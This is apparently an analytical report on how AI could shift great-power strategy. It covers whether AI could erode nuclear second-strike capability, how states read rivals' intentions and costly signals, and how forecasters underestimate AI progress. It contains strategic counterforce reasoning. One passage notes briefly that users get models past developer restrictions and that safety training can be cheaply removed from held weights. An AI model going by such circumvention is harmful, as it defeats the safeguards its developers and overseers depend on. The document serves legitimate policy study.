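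Even a very large lead would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that superintelligence could give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it first undermined a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation.

### The nuclear obstacle

AI that made a country richer or its army better would help it much less in a nuclear crisis than in a conventional war. Fearon compares conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by showing how much risk of nuclear war it will accept. Before nuclear weapons, an attacker had to defeat an army to reach the population behind it. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion because it could destroy cities in retaliation.

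This protection depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, discussed how AI could affect this ability on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. They described three ways to undermine a rival's second strike. A state could destroy all the rival's weapons in a "splendid first strike", disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or shoot down the missiles that survive.

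Suppose the rival has 300 warheads. Destroying 95 per cent of them would be an extraordinary military success but would leave 15, enough to devastate several large cities. If the attacker makes 300 independent strikes and each has a 99 per cent chance of destroying its warhead, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. On average, three warheads would survive. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need strikes that fail only about once in 2,850 attempts.

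Real failures often have a common cause, such as a software fault, so the strikes might not be independent. In the extreme case, the entire attack works 99 per cent of the time and fails completely otherwise. Each strike is still 99 per cent reliable, but the chance of total success is 99 per cent instead of 5, and a failure leaves the rival with all 300 warheads. Using a single AI system to find every target could make the strikes succeed or fail together in this way. The attacker would then be relying entirely on its estimate of that system's reliability, and both Fearon and Winter-Levy stress that nobody can test a disarming strike in advance.

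According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one submarine could leave most of a 300-warhead arsenal intact.

Missile defence could intercept some of the warheads that a first strike misses. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers it essential to any workable first strike. He writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. The table applies those figures to the 300-warhead example. It assumes that the attacker spreads its interceptors evenly, that they hit or miss independently, and that they cannot tell decoys from warheads.

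| Warheads that survive the first strike | Chance of stopping them all, no decoys | Chance with ten decoys per warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (95 per cent destroyed) | about 21 per cent | almost zero |
| 3 (99 per cent destroyed) | almost 100 per cent | about 25 per cent |

A first strike and a missile shield could in theory work together even if each is inadequate alone. Decoys undo much of the benefit, and they are usually much cheaper than interceptors.

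Strategists also disagree about whether a few surviving warheads would be enough to deter an attack. The prevailing view among academics is that they would, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal could devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. A leader who agreed with them would value AI that raised the share of warheads destroyed from 90 to 99 per cent, even though it fell short of a splendid first strike.

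### Could AI overcome it?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that cost, more than physics, has prevented disarming strikes. In the paper's illustration, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, so building a shield is not worthwhile. Pimpale expects AI to take over much of the design, testing and paperwork that make military hardware expensive, and thinks this could cut costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. If interceptors cost $100,000 and the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building the shield would make sense.

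A fall in the interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 is a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring its price down to the missile's, and the missile's owner could still add cheap decoys.

Even the tenfold cut looks ambitious given Pimpale's own evidence. At two rocket companies he examines, research and development account for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have between about a third and a half of their present costs, so the rest of the saving would have to come from production. Pimpale thinks much of it could, because component prices also cover research and testing. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

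Cheap satellites would also help find submarines. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers can detect even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface if the sky is clear. Underwater drones could then follow the submarines that the satellites had found. Winter-Levy replies that the ocean is vast and noisy, that some sensors would have to operate in contested waters, and that a defender can create false targets by playing recordings of submarines. Evidence from the Cold War offers some support for both views. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines, which were relatively noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, quite well, but never well enough for a splendid first strike.

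Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks. AI can search satellite images for these trucks far faster than human analysts can. A defender can respond by covering roads with netting, building dummy trucks or making the real ones drive faster, none of which requires advanced AI. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could get around these defenses by striking without warning in peacetime, when the trucks sit in known garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. The defender could keep more of both on the move at all times, but that would be expensive and would raise the risk of accidents.

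Attacks on command networks are the hardest route to assess, because outsiders know little about the networks' weaknesses. Winter-Levy thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to disrupt these networks. But the American network has more than 150 different systems, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Fearon expects states to isolate their critical systems more strictly from outside networks, and he thinks the damage from a cyberattack would probably be temporary. Some arrangements do not depend on a working network. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if an attack has destroyed the country. The letter may contain an order to retaliate.

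Fearon also objects to answering every countermeasure by imagining a further AI ability that defeats it. He argues that if AI could do anything the laws of physics permit, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it immediately. He prefers to look for things AI could not do, such as predict a general's private coin toss or supply missing information about thousands of interacting parts. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a state from smuggling a bomb into an enemy port. These are good reasons to think no attacker could be certain of success, but they would matter less to a leader willing to gamble.

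The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, which Winter-Levy attributes partly to public opinion and to a wish not to start another war. Pimpale thinks precise, low-yield warheads could weaken such inhibitions by reducing the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands. He also argues that a state able to disarm its rival could extract concessions without firing anything.

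AI could change the balance of power without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because most states have no nuclear weapons and nuclear powers could still lose territory they do not consider vital. Fearon suggests that better targeting might help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI would favour the defence in conventional war once more than one state had it, because attackers have to expose themselves by crossing open ground.

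### Invention and adoption

A state that builds the best AI may still gain less power from it than a rival that uses it better. Mitre cites *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), in which the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that armed forces need both money and a capacity for organisational change to adopt an innovation. How much of each an innovation requires determines which states benefit. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but did not force armies to reorganise completely, so they suited rich, established powers. Carrier warfare required money and a navy willing to stop organising itself around battleships. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the United States and Japan made better use of it.

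Frontier AI probably requires a lot of both, although a state can save money by downloading an open-weight model. In the OpenAI study *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), former US navy secretary Richard Danzig says that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it. He compares a force that cannot absorb the technology to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

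Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, applies a similar idea to whole economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, favour the countries that spread them most widely through their industries, a process that takes decades. Germany led in important areas of science in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose further, in part because it trained many ordinary engineers and used machine tools across many industries. In 2023, Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to war. According to *Against racing to AGI*, they think AI advances are unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance.

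Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast society changes. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, while clinical trials still take years. They also ask how institutions could remove such bottlenecks, which goes further than *AI as Normal Technology*, the 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay in which Narayanan and Kapoor likened AI to electricity and the internet. An intelligence service that accepted their view would study how a rival buys weapons and trains officers as closely as it studied the rival's models. It might worry most about a state with slightly weaker AI that was reforming its armed forces quickly.

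Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. The researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended tasks. Detecting submarines involves both kinds of task, because a navy can test a new sensor on its own submarines but cannot test a plan to find every enemy submarine at the same time.

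Slow adoption protects a lagging state only if it leaves enough time to respond, and AI that speeds up research could shorten that time. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030, AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast. By 2040, the field would have made progress that would once have taken a century, and the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have gone on its first deployment.

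By speeding up research, AI could change the balance of power even if adoption stayed as slow as ever. Suppose a new detection system takes ten years to research and five to build, and a defender that learns of the project at the start needs seven years to produce a countermeasure. The defender is ready eight years before the system is finished. If AI cuts the research to one year and building still takes five, the system is finished after six years and the defender is exposed for a year.

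Winter-Levy accepts that this could happen. He thinks the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt, and he warns that such progress could open dangerous windows of vulnerability. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to gain the ability to disarm its rival. A defender could put up netting and build dummy trucks in that time, but it could hardly replace its submarines.

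The defender also has to notice the threat before it can respond. The missile shield Pimpale discusses might need about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, which would be hard to hide. However, he suggests an attacker might disguise space weapons as a data centre. Software that finds submarines in data a navy already collects would be much harder to detect, and Winter-Levy warns that other states might not know such a breakthrough had occurred.

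## How do states judge what a rival intends to do with AI?

A government that expects a rival to pull ahead in AI has to guess what the rival would do with its lead. Jervis defined an intention as what a state will do under given circumstances, but no state has ever held a decisive strategic advantage of this kind, so even the rival's own leaders may not know how they would use one.

Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato argue that great powers can never be confident about each other's intentions, and should assume the worst and watch capabilities. Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd reply that certainty is too high a standard. They think a state should cooperate once it is confident enough that the other side will do the same.

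*Identifying intentions* (Rostoks, 2017) describes this dispute and reports interviews with ten senior Latvian decision-makers about Russia. They considered Russia's military capabilities crucial, but they also looked at its illiberal politics, its government's power to manipulate public opinion and its breaches of international agreements. This makes sense because Russia will always be stronger than Latvia, so Latvians cannot judge from its strength alone when to worry.

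### Weapons, deeds and impressions

The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo compared three accounts of how states judge intentions in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013). According to the capabilities thesis, states look at a rival's armed forces and treat a build-up as a sign of hostility and a cut as a sign of goodwill. According to the behaviour thesis, they look at actions other than arming that involve real sacrifice or risk, such as invading a neighbour, withdrawing from a war or joining a binding institution, and they ignore statements that involve neither. Under the capabilities thesis, an arms control treaty should change minds when the weapons are removed, whereas under the behaviour thesis signing it should be enough.

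In her selective attention thesis, Yarhi-Milo argues that leaders and intelligence services notice different things. Leaders pick out evidence that fits their existing beliefs and give great weight to vivid experiences, such as a private meeting or a broken personal promise. Intelligence services put most of their effort into counting weapons, which are hard to hide and easy to track over the years. They also use these counts to judge intentions, because they are expert at counting weapons.

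She tested the three accounts on how the Carter and second Reagan administrations viewed the Soviet Union, and how Britain viewed Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials. In each of the three cases, she checked whether opinions changed when an account predicted they would, and whether officials cited the kind of evidence that should matter if that account were correct.

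Jimmy Carter took office in 1977 hoping for good relations with the Soviet Union. He and his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought it was at worst an opportunist that would take easy gains. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was more suspicious. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia against Somalia in early 1978, Brzezinski thought the intervention was part of a larger plan, while Vance thought the Soviets were exploiting a local opportunity. Brzezinski sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet behaviour into benign, neutral and malignant. The table left out Soviet weapons, although American officials agreed that the military balance was shifting in the Soviet Union's favour.

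Carter changed his mind when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The invasion was a costly action, but it also hurt him personally. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier and thought they had reached an understanding. Brezhnev told him that the Afghan government had asked for the troops, which Carter took as an insult to his intelligence. He concluded that the Soviet Union was expansionist. Vance thought the invasion was an aberration with a mainly defensive motive.

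American intelligence agencies hardly mentioned such actions in their joint estimates of Soviet intentions. They argued that the Soviet Union would become more assertive as its military advantage grew, and the agencies that rated its forces most highly expected the most aggression.

Ronald Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and still considered it expansionist in early 1987. By May 1988 he said the phrase belonged to another era. Some of the actions that persuaded him required real sacrifices from Mikhail Gorbachev, who accepted unequal cuts in medium-range missiles, began to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections with secret ballots. But Reagan also relied on his impressions from four summits, after which he regarded Gorbachev as something close to a friend. He was also impressed when some of the people he had told Gorbachev wanted to leave the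 Soviet Union received exit permits, although this was a small concession.

Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw no evidence in any of this that Soviet aims had changed. The intelligence agencies thought Gorbachev was stalling while he repaired the economy, and they did not revise their view until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan revised his. Because they had overestimated Soviet strategic forces, they also overstated Soviet hostility. Similarly, in the 1930s, Neville Chamberlain trusted his personal impression of Hitler, while Britain's military chiefs judged the danger of war largely by the pace of German rearmament.

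Yarhi-Milo concludes that the selective attention thesis fits all three cases best. The behaviour thesis explains some of the leaders' judgements, and the capabilities thesis mainly explains those of the intelligence services. She did not try to establish who judged the rival correctly. Reagan's personal impressions seem to have served him well, but Chamberlain's were disastrous. Because all three cases concern Western democracies judging authoritarian rivals, they are weak evidence of how China's leaders would judge an American AI programme.

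If intelligence services treat AI as they treated missiles, they will tend to infer a rival's intentions from its stock of chips. That inference would be especially unreliable because, as *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues, general-purpose models are easy to convert from civilian to military use. Cold War analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities and then inferring Soviet intentions from those estimates. An analyst who assumes that China wants AI mainly for war could make the same mistake by counting every unexplained data centre as military.

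Leaders will probably judge a rival's intentions for AI by their meetings with its leader. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold AI talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent*). If Yarhi-Milo is right, what Trump and Xi thought of each other that week may matter more than the wording of either agreement.

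### What a reassuring gesture is worth

Any state can claim to be peaceful, so the claim proves very little. A costly signal is an action that reveals a state's intentions because a state with other intentions would lose too much by taking it. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that the cost must fall on a dishonest state. An honest state may lose nothing, for instance if it promises to forfeit something should it attack and then never attacks.

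Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is aggressive. The rival then opens its largest AI data centres to foreign inspectors. The government believes that 90 per cent of benign states and 60 per cent of aggressive ones would do this. By its initial estimate, 70 out of 100 such rivals would be benign, and 63 of those would let the inspectors in. The other 30 would be aggressive, and 18 of those would let them in. So 18 of the 81 rivals that open their data centres would be aggressive, and the chance that this rival is aggressive falls from 30 per cent to about 22 per cent.

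The table shows how much depends on the 60 per cent. It keeps the other two numbers the same.

| Aggressive states that would let inspectors in | Chance the rival is aggressive if it does | Chance if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | about 5 per cent | about 79 per cent |
| 60 per cent | about 22 per cent | about 63 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 30 per cent | 30 per cent |

In the bottom row, aggressive states let inspectors in just as readily as benign ones, so the government learns nothing about a rival's intentions from being given access. Two officials can therefore see the same gesture, do the arithmetic correctly and still reach different conclusions, because they disagree about what an aggressive state would do. Weinberger seems to have believed that an aggressive Soviet leader would make the same gestures Gorbachev was making. Yarhi-Milo adds that some leaders do not update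 their beliefs at all, even when the evidence is good.

Yoder argues that states find it harder to show that they are peaceful than to show that they will fight. A state that wants to look determined can buy weapons, which also help it if war comes. To look peaceful, it usually has to give up some security, and even a benign state may refuse because it has other enemies. If the United States slowed its AI laboratories to reassure China, it would also lose some of its advantage over Russia. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of aggression than the table suggests.

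A rival's motives can also be unclear. Yoder gives the example of China's push for control of the South China Sea, which might be about natural resources, national identity, regional military power or control of trade routes. The United States would worry much more about the last two. Similarly, a state building large data centres could say that it wants economic growth. It would have good reason to say so whatever its real aim, because a harmless explanation can reassure its rivals.

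### Why AI makes reassurance harder

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to "trample" them, meaning to destroy their independence. Drawing on the political scientist Robert Powell, they argue that a rival that expects to be trampled may prefer to fight while it still can. They describe two problems that AI makes worse.

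The power shift problem is that a signal the United States sends today must show something about how it would behave once it was far more powerful. By then, it could gain more from breaking a promise than it would lose from any penalty other countries could still impose. Even the threat of losing money might not deter it, because a sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer.

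Ordinary rising powers pose a milder form of this problem. Yoder notes that China cooperated with American-led institutions in the early 2000s, but that a hostile China would have done so too, because cooperation let it grow without provoking the United States. A state that expects a decisive advantage has even more reason to behave well until it gets one. This incentive moves the rival towards the bottom row of the table.

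The type shift problem is that a state's intentions may change once it has gained power. Game theorists call a state's hidden characteristics its "type" and, unlike Jervis, usually assume that they stay fixed. Suppose the inspections have lowered the chance that the rival is aggressive to 22 per cent, but a benign rival has a 10 per cent chance of turning aggressive before it gains the advantage. The chance that the rival will be aggressive when it gains the advantage is then 22 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 78, or about 30 per cent, which is where it stood before the inspections. Without the inspections it would have been 37 per cent, so they still helped.

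Patell and Guest warn that rivals may expect a state's intentions to worsen as it nears dominance, on the principle that power corrupts. They think regular diplomacy could help a little, because each meeting gives new evidence of what the other side currently wants. This is probably the best argument for the Super Intelligence Dialogue, even if delegates could say most of what they say there without meaning it.

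### Promises, payments and locks

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can tie his hands by making a commitment that he will be punished for breaking later, usually by voters, or sink costs by spending money immediately, for example to mobilise troops.

The United States could commit itself to restraint on AI by publicly vowing to use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty. It could also require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, which would make breaking the vow more embarrassing. Patell and Guest show with a simple model that this works only if the penalty for breaking the vow is at least as large as the gain. Suppose an aggressive American government values dominance at 500 units. It will break the vow if the penalty is 50 units, but keep it if the penalty is 500 or more.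 With a penalty that large, rivals can rely on the vow without knowing whether the government is aggressive.

Such a large penalty is hard to arrange. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China if the United States gained from it. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders for breaking assurances less than for failing to carry out threats, or not at all. Foreign governments would be angrier but might no longer have the power to respond.

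CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites large investments in AI testing facilities as an example of sunk costs. Such investments may show that a government takes safety seriously, but Patell and Guest's model implies that they cannot show that it would refrain from dominating others. Suppose a preventive war would leave the United States 100 units worse off, and dominance is again worth 500 to an aggressive government but nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would spend up to 100 to prevent the war, while the aggressive one would spend up to 600 because avoiding the war would also let it dominate. Any investment too expensive for the aggressive government would therefore also be too expensive for the restrained one.

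An intermediate option is for a state to accept a cost up front that it can recover by behaving well, which the political scientist Kai Quek calls a reducible cost. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. In experiments reported in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found that reducible costs could make a signal more credible even when they were low, whereas the other kinds he tested needed to be high. But the United States would have to value the chips more than dominance, and an American force strong enough to overpower a rival might also be able to take them back.

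Patell and Guest's most ambitious proposal is the foreclosure guarantee, an action that makes trampling extremely difficult or impossible. For example, the United States could build its AI systems to refuse to design a disarming weapon, no matter who asked. A rival that was sure of this would not have to trust American leaders.

Convincing the rival would be very difficult. Users often get AI models to do things that the developers have tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo much of its safety training. The rival would have to check every system it knew about and satisfy itself that there were no secret ones. A model that refused to design weapons might still speed up research that led to weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Blocking all of that would mean giving up a great deal of useful science.

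Narrower limits are more practical. Patell and Guest mention a missile that disables itself if it enters a particular country's airspace, which only requires it to detect its own location. A weapon that could fire only in self-defence would have to determine who had started the war, and both sides would try to fool it. But limits on one kind of missile would not reassure a rival much if the United States had plenty of other weapons.

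### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest accept that restraint would be hard to prove to a rival that was sure the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it, but they argue that real governments are much less certain. A rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it against other countries. It may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case American promises only have to hold until then.

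In their model, a rival gains from a preventive war only if the chance of being trampled is greater than the harm from the war divided by the harm from being trampled. If war would be a tenth as bad as being trampled, the threshold is 10 per cent. Suppose a rival sees a 30 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 30 per cent chance that the United States would use it to trample others. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 4.5 per cent, so this rival would not attack even without reassurance. A rival that was certain the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it would put the chance at 30 per cent. An American gesture that reduced this to 22 per cent would still leave it well above the threshold.

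This is a good answer to the claim that reassurance is hopeless, but it depends on doubts that could disappear as AI improves. If the first rival came to believe that a decisive advantage was certainly possible and that the United States had an 80 per cent chance of getting it, its estimate would rise from 4.5 to 24 per cent. The same gesture would lower that only to about 18 per cent. Reassurance would be most useful before the rival came to believe this, when American leaders might see little need for it. It could also backfire, because new rules for AI-derived weapons might lead the rival to think that the United States was close to having some.

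The worried state can also try to get better evidence of its rival's intentions. Yoder suggests that it maintain limited containment whatever the rival does. An aggressive rival then gains less by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour is stronger evidence of friendly intentions. Permanent limits on chip exports would be one version of this policy, though they could set off a spiral of hostility with a benign rival.

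### Whose intentions count?

Private companies build the leading American models, so a foreign government has to judge the companies' intentions as well as Washington's. CSET points out that companies may not want the same things as their home state. A company's promise never to let its models guide weapons would reassure a rival only if the US government could neither override it nor go to another supplier.

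The US government's conduct in 2026 makes such promises less reassuring. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a directive of 5 June that ordered agencies to drop their contracts with any AI company that restricts official use of its products. OpenAI also reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. A Chinese analyst could reasonably infer that a company's restrictions would not bind the American state for long. But an executive order issued three days before the directive only asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for safety testing. Chatham House calls the government's approach volatile, so its conduct this year may not predict how it will treat AI companies when the stakes are higher.

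Patell and Guest think the difference between company and state matters less than it seems. The US government can buy what the companies make, and in 2025 it gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military contracts worth up to $200 million each. Rivals may also assume a company has close ties to its government when it doesn't, as Chinese military researchers did with a Google DeepMind program that played the board game Go. If so, American leaders could not reassure China by pointing out that a dangerous model belonged to a private firm.

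Governments would also need AI firms' help to signal their intentions credibly. CSET says signals are more credible when public and private leaders send compatible messages. If the White House promised restraint while the head of a leading laboratory talked about permanent American dominance, a foreign government would have to guess which of them would have the final say.

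## How does the assumption that the present order will last distort the judgement?

Any estimate of a rival's capability or intentions depends partly on how much the analyst expects the world to change. The status quo assumption is the belief, often unstated, that the present order and pace of change will continue. A government that holds this belief may notice every improvement in a rival's AI and still conclude that nothing important will follow.

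Psychologists distinguish between cognitive bias, which comes from the shortcuts people use to make sense of too much information, and motivated bias, which comes from what they want to be true. Better evidence can often correct a cognitive bias, but it is less effective against a motivated one, because the official needs a comforting answer.

### Fitting the evidence to the belief

Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people fit new information to the beliefs they already hold. He did not think this was irrational in itself, because most evidence about foreign governments is ambiguous, and an analyst who changed her mind after every odd report would never reach a stable judgement.

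An analyst can go badly wrong by explaining away many reports one at a time. Suppose she sees a 5 per cent chance that a rival has found a much better way to train AI, and then receives a report that is three times as likely if the rival has found one as if it hasn't. Her estimate should rise to about 14 per cent, so she can still reasonably think there was no breakthrough. But after four more independent reports of the same strength, it should be about 93 per cent. If she dismisses each report as implausible and goes back to 5 per cent every time, her estimate will be far too low, even though each dismissal looked sensible.

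### Assuming the rival thinks as we do

A state that is comfortable with the present order can easily assume that its rival is too, or at least that the rival would not risk much to overturn it. Intelligence analysts call this mistake mirror-imaging, and Nehru's belief that China would not attack a fellow socialist country may be an example. A rival that cannot win under the present rules has more to gain from a technology that changes them, and it may take chances that look reckless to the leading state.

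Officials who regard AI as an ordinary commercial technology will tend to expect a rival to treat it that way, and may miss a crash programme. Those who expect superintelligence soon may mistake a rival's plan for cloud computing for an attempt to build it. An analyst who knows little about the other side's leaders can often reasonably ask what her own government would do, but it is dangerous to forget that the answer is a guess.

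### When a threat would be expensive to meet

Suppose a state sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival's AI will be able to find its missile submarines, a loss it values at 500 units. The expected loss is 100. A countermeasure that removes the danger costs 60, so it is worth buying. A minister who does not want to spend the money might persuade himself that the chance is only 10 per cent. The expected loss is then 50, and the countermeasure no longer looks worthwhile. He has counted the cost twice, once as a proper reason to hesitate over the purchase and again as a reason to think the threat less likely, though it has no bearing on whether the rival can find the submarines.

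Whole groups can have such motives. *Threat assessment, the state, and foreign policy* (2012) uses Britain between the world wars to illustrate a theory of how states define threats when domestic interests disagree about them. With AI, a finance ministry has reasons to doubt that a capability is a threat, while a defence contractor has reasons to believe it is.

Wishful thinking is hard to prove. Jervis thought in 1976 that the evidence for it in foreign policy was weaker than most people assumed, because leaders' expectations could often explain the same mistakes. An official who plays down a rival's AI because the response would be expensive may write the same memo as one who honestly expects slow progress.

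### Drawing a straight line

People also tend to extend recent change in a straight line. If a measure of AI capability has risen from 1 to 2 in four months, a linear forecast adds another point every four months, while an exponential forecast doubles the measure every four months.

| Months from now | Linear forecast | Exponential forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 |
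| 12 | 5 | 16 |
| 24 | 8 | 128 |

The forecasts are still so close after four months that they might be impossible to tell apart with a rough measurement, but after a year one is more than three times the other. A government that waits for clear evidence of which forecast is right will lose much of the time it had to respond.

The best-known real measure of this kind is the time horizon, published by the evaluator METR. METR times skilled people on tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled people, that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential curve fits the results from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line.

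The early estimate was that the time horizon doubles about every seven months, which would multiply it by 3.3 in a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would multiply it by eight.

Even a forecaster who expects exponential growth can underestimate progress. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24 in case progress had sped up. By early March, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative. But the margin of error on the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and a sceptic could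 have cited the low end to argue that little had changed.

### How good are the measurements?

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set it was using in May, because too few of the tasks are that long. The growth rate of these horizons is more certain than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

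Some doublings of an AI's time horizon can be harder than others, even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

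There is also evidence that progress has accelerated. Epoch AI finds a clear speed-up since 2024, when reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, appeared. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's general index in November, scoring higher than expected from an earlier trend for reasoning models.

AI may now be contributing to its own progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the central estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. He adds that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the acceleration. If the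 doubling time in the table fell from four months to two, the measure would reach 128 in one year instead of two. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so a foreign government could not check the estimate.

Progress on real work looks much slower than benchmarks suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google. The OpenAI data come from the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). One extrapolation implies that by 1 September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work, which works out at about 12 minutes. The gap is also growing, according to Naam. Naam discusses the objection that some of the difference may come from tasks no model could have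 done, but this probably does not explain a factor of 133.

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the results, whereas real work often depends on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. Newsroom America reports that the update added more open-ended tasks, such as designing a new evaluation of AI, and that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

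A state should therefore not assume that every dangerous capability grows at the same rate. Writing attack code resembles METR's tasks because the attack either works or it doesn't, so a linear forecast of a rival's hacking ability would probably be far too low. Planning a military campaign is more like the open-ended work, where the evidence for rapid doubling is much weaker.

### Who underestimated AI?

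Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months.

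| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32 per cent by end of 2026 (Todd) | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23 per cent by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 per cent by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 per cent time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
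| Work tasks done with AI help | 4 per cent by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7 per cent |
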